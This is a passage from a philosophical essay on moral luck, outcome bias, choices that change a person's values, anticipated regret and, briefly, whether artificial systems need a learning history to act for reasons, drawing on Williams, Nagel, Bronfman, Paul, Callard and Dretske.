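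Intrinsic luck mostly concerns Gauguin himself in his case, but in Anna Karenina's it also depends on someone else. In Tolstoy's novel, Anna leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and the relationship breaks down because it has to make up for everything she has lost. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended without failing in this way. If he had killed himself, Williams would count that as an intrinsic failure. Williams thinks Anna's own suicide is partly a response to what she did to others. Only the life she hoped for could have justified what she did, and that hope proved mistaken.

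### What kind of justification Williams means

Despite the title, Williams says he will concentrate on rational justification and leave morality until the end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* also reads him this way and concludes that, on his view, rational justification sometimes depends on luck. Williams doesn't think success would entitle Gauguin to his family's forgiveness. They could still reproach him, and he might have no answer they ought to accept.

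At the end of the essay, Williams is willing to grant that success doesn't justify Gauguin morally, but he still thinks that luck affects how Gauguin's life stands in relation to morality. If Gauguin fails, he has only his regret for what he did to his family. If he succeeds, he has something to weigh against that regret, and people who value his paintings have reason to be glad that he went.

Williams also recognises the ordinary sense in which a decision can be reasonable whatever its outcome. Making such a decision involves thinking consistently, assessing probabilities sensibly and doing things in a sensible order. He expects Gauguin and Anna to think as carefully as their situations allow, and says we might take them less seriously if they didn't. But he thinks that when they look back, they won't judge what they did mainly by how well they deliberated.

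If Williams's kind of justification is a kind of rationality, his view conflicts with the time-slice view. Two Gauguins could leave home in identical states of mind, one with a great gift and the other without. Williams would call only the first justified, assuming nothing else prevents him from succeeding. But this pair doesn't isolate the effect of later events, because the first man may already have his gift when he leaves, although neither man can tell. If so, the men already differ when they leave in a fact outside their minds, as Broome's hotel guest would differ from a guest whose hotel is not on fire.

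To isolate the effect of later events, we can compare two equally gifted Gauguins, one of whom breaks his wrist at sea. For Williams, the one who succeeds is justified, while the injured one is neither justified nor unjustified. Justification therefore depends on later events, but less than the slogan about success suggests, since the accident doesn't make the injured man's choice unjustified. The dependence is stronger in Anna's case, because much of what went wrong between her and Vronsky developed after she left.

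### Nagel's reply

In his reply, also titled *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel agrees that luck affects moral judgement. A driver who hasn't had his brakes checked will blame himself slightly if nothing happens, but far more if he kills a child because he can't stop in time, though his negligence is the same in both cases. The Decembrists, who led Russian troops in a revolt against the tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won. Because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. Nagel thinks we can assess such a decision by what people could know at the time, but that we can also assess it by its outcome, because the outcome determines what they have done.

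Nagel nevertheless denies that Gauguin is an example of moral luck. If success can't justify Gauguin to other people but still determines his deepest feelings about leaving, this shows only that those feelings need not be moral. A moral verdict would follow from a conditional judgement that anyone could make before he left: success will justify him if he becomes a great painter, and leaving will be unforgivable if he doesn't. The verdict wouldn't depend on how success or failure changed his own point of view.

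Williams answers that a justification can be moral even if it doesn't silence every complaint. A politician might cheat some people to bring about something the rest of us have good reason to want. We can approve of the choice while admitting that it wronged those people, who needn't accept the politician's justification. This seems right, but Williams sees that Gauguin isn't much like the politician, who acts for a public good.

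The objection also doesn't affect Williams's main claim, which is about rational justification. But the idea of a conditional verdict creates a difficulty for that claim. If Gauguin can say before he leaves what success and failure would each mean, why shouldn't he consider how likely each is and decide accordingly?

### Why not just weigh the chances?

Decision theorists would treat Gauguin like the two ticket buyers, who chose equally well although only one won. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), warns against the "bad-outcomes-bad-decision-fallacy" of calling a gamble irrational because it lost. On this view, Gauguin should weigh his chance of success against the harm to his family, and his later success or failure does not affect whether he chose rationally.

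Gauguin can roughly estimate his chances of being a genius, although Williams could reply that nothing Gauguin knows supports such an estimate. A man who has painted for ten years, and whose work other painters admire, has better grounds for hope than one who has never finished a canvas. Neither can give an exact probability, but the second would be foolish to abandon his family, even if he later turned out to be a genius.

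A more interesting defence starts from Williams's view that someone is satisfied with a decision that turned out badly when they find nothing to learn from it and would decide the same way next time. This makes sense for an investor who will make hundreds of similar choices. Gauguin won't get a second chance to leave home and become a painter, so a sound method would be little comfort to him if he failed. Still, most people considering a heart transplant won't face that choice twice either, and the odds matter as much to them as they would to someone who did. Their method can be the right one even if it doesn't console them when they are unlucky.

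Williams's best defence is that weighing the chances requires a fixed scale on which to compare the outcomes, and Gauguin doesn't have one. If he succeeds, he will judge his choice from within a life that owes much of its meaning to his painting. If he fails, he will judge it from a life without that meaning. Williams sees no neutral currency for comparing the two, and he criticises John Rawls for assuming that people can plan their lives as if they could see the whole of them at once. (How to assess choices that change a person's values is a large problem in itself.)

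This may show that Gauguin can't calculate whether to go, but it doesn't follow that his later success can settle whether going was rational. If he can't rank the two lives, he is in a position like Kay's when she couldn't rank a beach holiday against a painting course, and both leaving and staying may have been rationally permissible from the start. He would then learn from his success which life he got, but it wouldn't make his choice any more rational.

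One could also take Williams to be describing what Peterson calls a right decision rather than a rational one. But for Peterson, a right decision is just one that leads to the best available outcome, so if Gauguin would have done better to stay, his decision to leave was wrong whether he failed because he lacked talent or because he broke his wrist. The difference matters to Williams because a lack of talent would show that Gauguin's hopes for himself were mistaken, while a broken wrist wouldn't. This distinction is important, but it is closer to the one between true and false beliefs than to the one between rational and irrational choices, since people can have excellent reasons for beliefs that turn out to be false.

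### What regret can show

Regret is central to Williams's argument, and he doesn't think it always implies a mistake. In his best-known example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that even a passenger beside him won't feel, which Williams calls agent-regret, and he may want to make amends. People will rightly try to console him, but they would have doubts about him if he got over it too easily.

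The driver's regret doesn't show that he drove badly, so it isn't obvious why a failed Gauguin's regret should show that he was unjustified in leaving. Williams answers that people can usually regret a result while standing by the way they decided. An investor who loses money on a sensible purchase regrets the loss, but identifies more with a sensible way of choosing investments than with that particular purchase. Gauguin, by contrast, identifies with his painting. If he succeeds, he can't welcome the life he has made and also regret, at a deeper level, the decision that led to it. If he fails and finds no other project to replace painting, his deepest regret will be about the decision itself. Williams says success can justify the decision for him in this sense.

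Williams is probably right that people look back on some choices in this way. But suppose a mother agrees to an operation that has a 95 percent chance of saving her son and is his only hope, and he dies during it. For the rest of her life, she may wish more than anything that she hadn't signed the form, and pride in her careful reasoning won't make up for it. Friends who tell her that the decision was still reasonable are right.

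Williams could say that the son's death was bad extrinsic luck, which doesn't make his mother unjustified. The operation failed, but nothing has shown that she was wrong to want it. That verdict seems correct, but it depends on the kind of luck involved, not on how deeply she regrets her decision. We would then need some reason other than regret to think that intrinsic failure makes a choice irrational.

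Another of Williams's examples suggests that success does little to justify an action. A trustee gambles with money that belongs to young children, and wins. Williams says that winning doesn't even begin to remove the objection to what the trustee did. Gauguin's family resemble those children, because he has risked their lives as well as his own. Williams can consistently reply that the children's and the family's complaints come from other people, whereas he is concerned with how Gauguin can see his own choice. But this reply narrows his claim, because a time-slice theorist can agree that success changes what Gauguin can feel about leaving and still deny that it changes whether leaving was rational.

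### Outcomes as evidence

Later events could matter in a more modest way. In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman argues that they can be evidence of whether an earlier prediction was reasonable. In his example, a fictional basketball star must choose between Cleveland and Miami. A fan who has read everything about the decision thinks the evidence favours Cleveland, but isn't sure they have weighed it correctly. The player then chooses Miami, which Bronfman thinks gives the fan some evidence that it was never reasonable to expect Cleveland.

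The argument treats claims about what is reasonable as hypotheses that make predictions:

1. People should be more confident that something will happen on the assumption that their evidence supports expecting it than on the assumption that it doesn't.
2. If something is more likely on a hypothesis than on its denial, then learning that it has happened is evidence for the hypothesis.
3. There is no special reason to exempt hypotheses about what is reasonable.
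4. So when the thing happens, people gain evidence that it was reasonable to expect it.

In support of the opening premise, Bronfman points out that we defer to people who reason better than we do. Someone who has read all the relevant laws but is unsure how they fit together should be influenced by an expert lawyer's opinion, even if the lawyer has read nothing more. The conclusion of ideal reasoning from the same material should count for at least as much.

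He allows exceptions. Suppose a life raft is less likely to reach the shore if it is full, and all the passengers have the same evidence about whether it will get there. If the evidence supports confidence, more of them will climb aboard, which makes the raft less safe, so the premise might fail. The argument also doesn't apply where people should already be certain what their evidence supports, but most difficult predictions are not like this.

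We can apply the same idea to Gauguin. An art dealer has seen every picture he painted before he left. She is unsure whether they gave him good grounds for confidence, and puts the probability that they did at 0.5. She thinks that, if he arrives safely, he has a 40 percent chance of success if his grounds were good and a 10 percent chance if they were poor. If he succeeds, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that his grounds were good:

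(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8.

If he arrives safely but fails as a painter, it is:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

So the dealer should think better of his judgement if he succeeds and slightly worse of it if he fails. If she had already been certain that his grounds were good, his failure would not have changed her opinion at all. The outcome is therefore evidence of how good his judgement was on the day he left, but does not make it any better or worse, which is compatible with the time-slice view.

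The example also suggests another explanation for Williams's distinction between kinds of luck. Gauguin is just as likely to break his wrist at sea whether or not he had good grounds for confidence, so if he breaks it, the dealer's probability that his grounds were good should stay at 0.5. He is more likely to fail as a painter if his grounds were poor, so that failure should lower the probability. Perhaps only intrinsic failure seems to show that Gauguin was unjustified because only intrinsic failure is evidence that he misjudged himself. Williams would reject this explanation, since he thinks the outcome matters even when there is nothing more to learn about how well Gauguin deliberated.

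Bronfman considers the complaint that it is unfair to criticise people based on something they couldn't have known. He replies that such criticism can be correct but unfair in tone. A critic who relies on the outcome should admit that they might well have made the same prediction.

### Experiments on outcome bias

In practice, people may give outcomes much more weight than this argument allows. Psychologists distinguish two ways of doing so. Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, is the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was once one knows that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result gives no further evidence of the decision's quality. To isolate this bias, Baron and Hershey gave people all the information that the decision makers had.

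In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they gave it 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Each of the 20 participants judged both versions, mixed in with 13 other cases. Across all the pairs that differed only in outcome, participants rated the successful decision higher 44 percent of the time, the unsuccessful one higher 9 percent, and the two equally otherwise. The researchers asked eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

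Another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, which left even less room for hidden information. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the 40 participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The wheel's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that decision at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

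In one experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for them both, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was ordinary and the other contained an unknown mixture of red and black. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after drawing a black card, but not after drawing a red one, since the red card was evidence that the unknown deck contained more red cards. So the classmate who lost made the better decision. But when the classmate had won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

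The replication reported in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* used the heart operation, but each of its 692 participants saw only one outcome. They rated the decision at 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, was 1.10 when the doctor made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Only 44 participants said that outcomes shouldn't count, and their ratings showed the effect too (*d* = 0.64). Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, so most participants in the replication, unlike the few whom Baron and Hershey asked, were not violating a standard they accepted.

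### Comparing both outcomes side by side

Moral judgements show a similar effect, but it shrinks when people see both outcomes together. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery described a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath while she answers the phone. In one version, she comes back after five minutes to find him drowned. In the other, a different mother does the same and finds her son standing where she left him. In one group, 196 people each read a single version, while another group of 95 read both and judged each mother.

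| Judgement | Effect of outcome when people read one version (*d*) | Effect of outcome when people read both (*d*) | Share of people reading both who judged the mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong she was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects on permissibility were too small to distinguish from chance. In a further study, 89 people compared the mothers directly. About 87 percent agreed that the two were equally blameworthy, but only 52 percent agreed that they deserved the same punishment.

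Another study, with 566 people, examined why outcomes matter to those who read only one version. Those who read about the drowning estimated that the probability of an accident had been 59 percent on average, compared with 47 percent among those who read that the boy was safe. The drowning group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have realised the danger, but not that she had realised it. This suggests that hindsight makes the accident seem more predictable, which makes the mother seem more negligent.

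Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), found a similar pattern in ten preregistered experiments with a total of 2,043 people. In their main story, a farmer decides not to protect her workers' lodgings against floods. When people read only one ending, a fatal flood had an effect of *d* = 0.70 on blame and 1.18 on punishment. When people compared both endings, these effects fell to 0.49 and 0.63. More than 60 percent then blamed the two farmers equally, but a substantial minority still took the outcome into account, and the effect on blame remained moderate. The most effective remedy they tried was having an expert say how likely the flood had been beforehand.

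They suggest that if a factor affects people's judgements of single cases but not their judgements of two cases side by side, there is at least preliminary reason to call its effect a bias. Bronfman's argument shows why this test isn't conclusive. A reader who learns only that the boy drowned gains some evidence about how dangerous it was to leave him there, while a reader who sees the same behaviour end in both ways has evidence on both sides, so the difference in judgements can reasonably disappear. Similarly, readers who have the expert's estimate have much less to infer from the flood. Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment is better evidence of a bias because the participants already knew the odds.

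### Do the experiments count against Williams?

They do weaken one reason for agreeing with Williams. If a reader feels that the successful Gauguin must have made a better decision than the failed one, that feeling is unreliable, since people feel the same about a man who wins at roulette. Williams's example is especially likely to produce this feeling because most readers know that the real Gauguin became famous.

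But Williams's claim is about what Gauguin can coherently think of his own choice once he knows how it turned out, not about whether success shows that he deliberated well. The participants in these experiments judged other people's decisions, and Baron and Hershey say they didn't test how people judge their own. No one in the stories was staking the meaning of their life on a project, either. The floods, drownings and roulette wheels are also more like the broken wrist than like a lack of talent. Williams holds that bad extrinsic luck doesn't make a choice unjustified, so it isn't a problem for his view if people judge the lucky and unlucky mothers alike.

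Kneer and Machery's findings are a bigger problem for Nagel. In one of his examples, a parent carelessly leaves a baby in a running bath and realises, while rushing back upstairs, that they will have done something awful if the baby has drowned but will only have been careless if not. He takes this to show that people can say in advance how their moral verdict will depend on the result. Yet when Kneer and Machery asked people to consider two mothers who made a very similar mistake, one with each result, most blamed them equally.

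Nagel could reply that this is half of the problem he described. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that people accept in the abstract that only intentions should matter, but that actual consequences still affect their feelings about particular cases. The people who compared the mothers were well placed to notice the general principle, while those who read about one mother had only a particular case. On this reading, the experiments confirm that the two ways of judging conflict. They don't show that people judge correctly when they compare cases, although that judgement seems more trustworthy because it is less likely to depend on a mistake about the odds.

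A fairer test of Williams would describe three painters who leave their families with the same evidence of talent. One succeeds, one proves to have no gift, and one breaks his wrist on the voyage. Participants would read about all three and say separately whether each man's choice was reasonable and whether he could later be glad he had made it. They might call the three choices equally reasonable but think that only the successful painter could be glad he left. In that case, they would agree with Williams about how the painters can look back on their choices, and with the time-slice view about whether leaving was rational.

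## Choices judged by values acquired later

Williams expected Gauguin to judge his departure from the perspective of whichever life it led to. Many less dramatic choices also change what the chooser cares about. Nora, an accountant, has inherited a hill farm. She enjoys company, concerts and living within walking distance of both. But she has watched two cousins take over farms, and she expects that if she farms too, in ten years she will care most about her flock and find her old evenings somewhat unsatisfying. If she sells, she will stay much as she is and be content. Farming looks worse than selling by her current values, but better by the values it would give her.

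MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, argues that only present values count, because a value can justify an action only while someone holds it. A present value can still give someone a reason to replace it. In one of MacIntosh's examples, a man wants to be attractive to women, but women find that desire unattractive, so the desire gives him a reason to lose it. Nora's love of concerts gives her no reason to stop loving them. On this view, she should take the farm only if doing so serves something she already cares about, which might include her own later happiness.

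MacIntosh is replying to an early book by Nagel, who held that reasons are timeless. On this view, if Nora will have a reason in ten years to want good stone walls, she already has a reason to start building them, and she would be treating her future self as less real than her present one if she ignored it. This is persuasive when the later reason will exist whatever she does. But Nora will care about walls only if she takes the farm. If she sells it, she will have other reasons, and it isn't clear how the timelessness of reasons could help her choose which set to bring about.

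Edna Ullmann-Margalit concluded that nothing could. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) quotes her description of such a chooser as straddling "two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". Siding with either would be arbitrary. Ullmann-Margalit recommended acting reasonably instead, by making the change smaller and easier to reverse. Nora, for example, could rent out the land for a year and help a cousin at lambing time.

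### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

L. A. Paul (not the Sarah Paul who criticised Tenenbaum) would say that Nora's forecast leaves out what matters most. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul imagines that Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. His minions praise the life. A friend who is already a vampire is sure that you would be happy too, but he says you can't understand the value of being a vampire until you are one. An experience is transformative in Paul's sense if you learn something from it that you could learn only by having it, and it also changes what you care about most. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

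Many people decide whether to have a child by comparing what life would be like with one and without one. Paul argues that they can't make this comparison, because they don't know what it is like to love their own child and so can't say how much that would be worth to them. Other parents can describe only their own experience. Having a child may also change people's preferences, so they don't know which preferences they will judge the outcome by. In Paul's example of people deciding whether to become vampires, the testimony of existing vampires has a further weakness, because being bitten may have changed what those vampires want.

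Critics doubt that the ignorance is so complete or matters so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's view that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives someone some evidence of what parenthood is like. Other critics imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that a person who relies on such testimony isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like for her, which is how people usually want to make this choice.

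Paul suggests choosing for the sake of discovery. On this view, if a woman wants to find out what parenthood is like and who she would become, having a child is rational for her, even if she can't predict how much she will enjoy it. This seems a weak reason for creating a person who will need looking after. It also gives no basis for choosing between two transformative options, and Callard objects that it would support having a child and emigrating equally well.

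The proposal does not make the rationality of the choice depend on later values. Two women who are equally curious and equally ignorant about what motherhood is like might both become mothers, and one might find it a joy while the other finds it mostly exhausting. Both acted on a wish they already had, to find out what it is like, and both found out.

### A student who never comes to love music

Callard gives later values a larger role. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) retells one of her examples with names added. Brad and Jane take the same music class. Brad wants only a good grade, while Jane also wants to learn to appreciate music for its own sake. She can't yet say what is so good about symphonies, and she promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end.

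Jane's behaviour is hard to explain if a new value must either follow from the values she already has or have no connection with them. In the first case the value wouldn't be truly new, and in the second, acquiring it would be something that happened to her, like an illness. Callard proposes a third possibility, aspiration, in which a person works to acquire a value she only partly grasps. The aspirant acts on what *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls a proleptic reason, which combines something that appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate, with a value that only the person she is trying to become will fully understand.

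Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, concludes that in aspiration the later self has authority over the earlier one. Jane, for example, looks up to the music lover she hopes to be, and that person's understanding of music is the standard for judging Jane's present efforts. The full justification for those efforts comes "only at the end of the story". In contrast, when someone resolves to give up smoking, the earlier self sets a standard for the later one to meet.

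Another student, Joan, starts the class in exactly Jane's state of mind, listens to the same symphonies and promises herself the same chocolate. After three years Jane loves music, while Joan is still bored and gives up. If Jane's reason to enrol came from the music lover she later became, Joan had no such reason, and it seems that only Jane was rational to enrol, which would be forward dependence.

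Callard need not accept that result. She denies that the later self causes the earlier one's actions, and says that aspirants know they may end up with nothing. According to a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, a former aspirant can also legitimately grieve because she will never know what she is missing. It would be odd to say that Joan could legitimately grieve for this reason but never had a reason to try.

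Callard's reply to another objection suggests how Joan could have had one. The objection is that music's value already exists, so it could guide Jane without any help from her later self. Callard answers that pinching yourself to stay awake at a concert is normally a sign of not appreciating music. Jane's pinching counts as a response to music's value only because she does it so that one day she can listen without pinching. That seems right, but Joan pinches herself for the same purpose. Something is a half-built boat because its builder means it to become a boat, even if the yard burns down before she finishes. We may have to mention a love of music to describe Joan's efforts, but that doesn't mean she must ever acquire it.

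Acquiring the value would not always be enough to make the earlier choice rational, either. Callard assumes that the changes are for the better. A man who trained himself to love slot machines might later thank his younger self, but we wouldn't conclude that the effort was sensible. If the quality of the value matters, Jane's reason is good partly because music is worth loving, and that was equally true for Joan on the first day of class.

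Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier, and he began to enjoy things about it that he hadn't noticed before. His reasons changed over the months, but he always had enough reason to run. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it and she wants to know why. Most of us can't say much more about why we pursue our other goals. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, finds her examples strangely joyless because her aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. But a beginner who likes one tune has an ordinary reason to listen to another.

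Callard replies that such a list of separate reasons leaves out what Jane's efforts as a whole are aimed at. Chocolate explains why she sat through one opera, but not why she spent three years trying to need less chocolate. Her wish to understand what others hear in music, which she had from the beginning, does explain it.

### Sharing the decision between past, present and future

Richard Pettigrew doesn't choose between earlier and later values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a life as a series of selves, each with its own values, and asks the chooser to combine them in a weighted sum. As a student, Nora longed to farm. On a scale from 0 to 10, her values might look like this:

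| | As a student (weight 0.1) | Now (weight 0.4) | In ten years (weight 0.5) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the farm | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Sell it | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 |

The future figure for taking the farm is an average. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she will come to value farm life at 9 and a 20 percent chance that she will value it at 4, and 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. On these figures she should take the farm. If she moves a tenth of the weight from the future to the present, taking the farm totals 5.5 and selling totals 5.6, so she should sell. The method turns the disagreement about whose values count into a precise one about weights, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

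This sum uses only a forecast of the future, so if Nora turns out to be the one in five who never takes to farming, she was no less rational to try it. The role of the past is harder to settle. Nora's sister has the same present values and expectations, but she didn't care about farming as a student and would have given both options a 5. Her totals are 5.7 for farming and 5.9 for selling, so she should sell. If Nora has completely forgotten her old longing, the sisters may now be in the same state of mind and yet differ in what they should choose, which would be direct backward dependence. But Nora can't include a forgotten longing in her calculation. If the sum uses only what people now believe about their earlier values, the past matters only indirectly.

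The encyclopedia describes two objections that Paul raised in 2022. One is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like third parties whose interests she has to balance. The other is that his sum requires a common scale. An 8 from a contented farmer may not mean as much as an 8 from a restless accountant, and this seems hard to check. Pettigrew tries to align the scales by matching their intervals, but evidence about how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult.

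Hedden would hardly mind the first objection, because he thinks people should treat their own later opinions like anyone else's. But if he treated values the same way, he would have to explain why Nora's future love of the farm should count for more than the love felt by a stranger who wants to buy it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is young, she gives the child a bad start in life, though the child's life will be worth living. If she waited several years, she would have a different child and could give that one a better start. Parfit uses the case to ask what could be wrong with her choice when this child could not have had a better start. The case is also a good test of whether later approval can justify an earlier decision.

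Ten years later, the mother loves her son and is glad that she had him. She could have predicted this at fourteen, but the prediction was no reason to have a child then. If she had waited until she was twenty-four, she would have loved the child she had then and been just as glad that she had waited. By Bronfman's test for when outcomes are evidence, her gladness is little evidence that she chose well, because she would be glad even if she had chosen badly.

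Harman discusses this kind of inference, which is often good, in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). A man who dreads cold water but has enjoyed every swim should probably get in. The mother's case differs because her love for her son makes it reasonable for her to prefer what actually happened, even if waiting would have been better. Her preference can change without her learning anything she was missing at fourteen, because she did not yet have a son to love.

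In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that people who wholeheartedly affirm something in their lives must also affirm whatever was necessary for it. The girl's son wouldn't exist if she had waited, so she can't be wholly glad of him and still wish, all things considered, that she had waited. But Wallace thinks her decision remains unjustified. She can believe she was wrong to have a child at fourteen and also not want to undo it. Similarly, Gauguin may be unable to regret leaving his family even if he wasn't justified in leaving.

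A simpler case supports separating the two. A man's grandparents met in a refugee camp, so he and his daughter owe their existence to the war that drove his grandparents there. If he is wholly glad that his daughter exists, he may be unable to wish the war had not happened. Nobody would take his attitude as a defence of the people who started the war.

Nora's later contentment could be more informative, because it would come from caring about a way of life and not from loving a particular person who would otherwise not exist. If nine out of ten people who take over farms are glad they did, and nine out of ten who sell are glad too, she learns only that people settle into what they have. If most of those who sell regret it instead, she has some reason to keep the farm. In either case, her knowledge of other people's later judgements helps her choose before she has any of her own.

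### Expecting to regret it

People also decide by asking what they would regret. Regret usually involves believing that one should have done something else. *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper* (Schroeder 2018) uses an example from Donald Regan to show that this belief can be a bad guide to what one ought to do now, even though people are usually better informed later. Ten miners are in one of two shafts of a flooding mine, and a rescuer can't tell which. If she blocks the right shaft, all ten live. If she blocks the wrong one, all ten die. If she blocks neither, nine live. The miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one would save five on average, and she should block neither. Yet she knows that tomorrow, when she learns where the miners were, she will believe she should have blocked that shaft.

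If regret matters simply because it is unpleasant, hardly anyone should care about it enough to turn down a gamble like the one Schroeder describes. A man called Aditya can have $1 million for certain or a 90 percent chance of $10 million. If the extra $9 million is worth as much to him as the first million, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much as the sure million, before counting regret. He has a 10 percent chance of ending up with nothing and regretting his choice. That regret would have to be more than eight times as bad as $1 million is good to make the sure million the better choice, since 1.8 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.

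Schroeder still thinks that anticipated regret can sensibly guide major decisions. Dwight has spent eight years building a small company. A large competitor offers to buy it, double everyone's salary and drop the product. He would probably be happy with the new job, but he realises that he could deeply regret selling if it went badly, and he can't imagine regretting carrying on, so he turns the offer down. Schroeder explains that people want to be able to accept their lives as stories they have written themselves. The sale would always be a turning point in Dwight's story, and what he expects to regret helps him see which story he could accept.

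Dwight wants now to be able to live with his story, and he predicts his regret. If he carries on, goes bankrupt and bitterly regrets it after all, he will have been wrong about himself, but he was not irrational when he refused.

Decisions about having children again raise a problem. Parents seldom regret having had a particular child, because that would mean wishing someone they love had never existed, while people without children sometimes regret not having any. Anyone who wanted to avoid regret would then have reason to have a child, and then another, without end. Schroeder replies that people can usually escape regret by changing the story they tell. A woman who doesn't want children can expect that, if she had one, she would find a story in which it made sense, but she doesn't now hope to tell that story. This answer is plausible, and it implies that her later satisfaction wouldn't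 count in favor of having a child unless she now hoped to tell such a story.

### Coming to value what one has chosen

Once Nora has committed to the farm, she can spend the winter thinking about the concerts she is missing or she can learn to tell her sheep apart. Her happiness will depend on both her choice and how she regards it, but she can now change only how she regards it. If the effort reduces her enjoyment by 1 unit now and adds 3 later, it is worth making even by the values she brought from the city. This is a good reason to become fond of the farm, but it doesn't affect whether she should have taken it. She can love the place and still believe that, given what she knew then, she should have sold it. People in Eyster's model don't separate these judgements, because they adopt new preferences to justify their earlier choices.

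*Rationalization is rational* (2022) offers a more ambitious defence. Habits, instincts and social norms influence what people do, often without any reasoning, and these influences can contain useful information. People can make some of that information available to their reasoning by working out which beliefs and desires would have made sense of an action and then adopting them. A man who notices that he always walks home the long way, by the river, may decide that he likes the river. If he is right, he has discovered a reason he already had, and his later judgement is again evidence about the earlier choice.

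The classic evidence that this happens often is weaker than it looks. Since an experiment by Jack Brehm in 1956, psychologists have found that after choosing between two objects, people rate the one they chose higher than they did before and the one they rejected lower. Chen and Risen point out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. Someone who gives two mugs the same rating but likes the blue one slightly more will probably choose the blue one, and her second ratings may simply be more accurate than her first.

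Sharot (2010) tried to rule out the possibility that choices only reveal existing preferences by asking adults to rate holiday destinations before and after choosing between options they couldn't see. Their ratings rose for the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not for those a computer had chosen for them. This suggests that choosing can create a preference as well as reveal one. The participants may enjoy the holiday more because they think they picked it, but their higher ratings are no evidence that they picked well, since no hidden knowledge guided their choices.

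## Whether an artificial agent needs a learning history to act for reasons

Nobody doubts that Nora and Gauguin acted for reasons, good or bad, but whether an artificial system does so is disputed. We might say that a chess program moved its queen to protect its king, but few people would say that a thermostat has a reason to turn on the heating when a room gets cold. Some philosophers think the difference lies in the system's past, because its outputs are actions only if it learned to produce them. On this view, history plays a constitutive role, since it helps make an output an action.

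### How learning turns a signal into a reason

The best-known view of this kind is Fred Dretske's, which he set out in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske held that behaviour is action when thought governs it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Red pellets taste good, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Its pecking is an action because it meets these conditions:

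- An internal state of the bird is correlated with a feature of its surroundings.
- The bird learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The last condition is meant to ensure that what a thought is about helps explain what the thinker does. Dretske pointed out that when a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of her words does not help explain why. Similarly, a brain state might cause pecking because of its electrical properties alone. But in the trained bird, the state came to control pecking because it indicates red pellets. If it had occurred in response to gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded, and the connection would not have formed.

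This requirement is stronger than basing, which requires that a reason had an effect but doesn't require a history of learning. Suppose a second bird gets the same connection from a knock on the head. It pecks at red pellets just as reliably, but on Dretske's account the reason it pecks is not that it thinks a pellet is there.

Daniel Dennett asked why learning should be necessary, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. One answer is that otherwise too many things would count as agents, including thermostats and some plants. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating, and a plant called the scarlet gilia has flowers that change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer unsatisfying on its own, and adds that agents arguably need some independence from the information that went into making them. Thermostats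 and plants are also extremely simple, which may be why we don't regard them as agents. A creature as flexible as a bird that had never learned anything would be a better test.

### Learning from answers and learning from consequences

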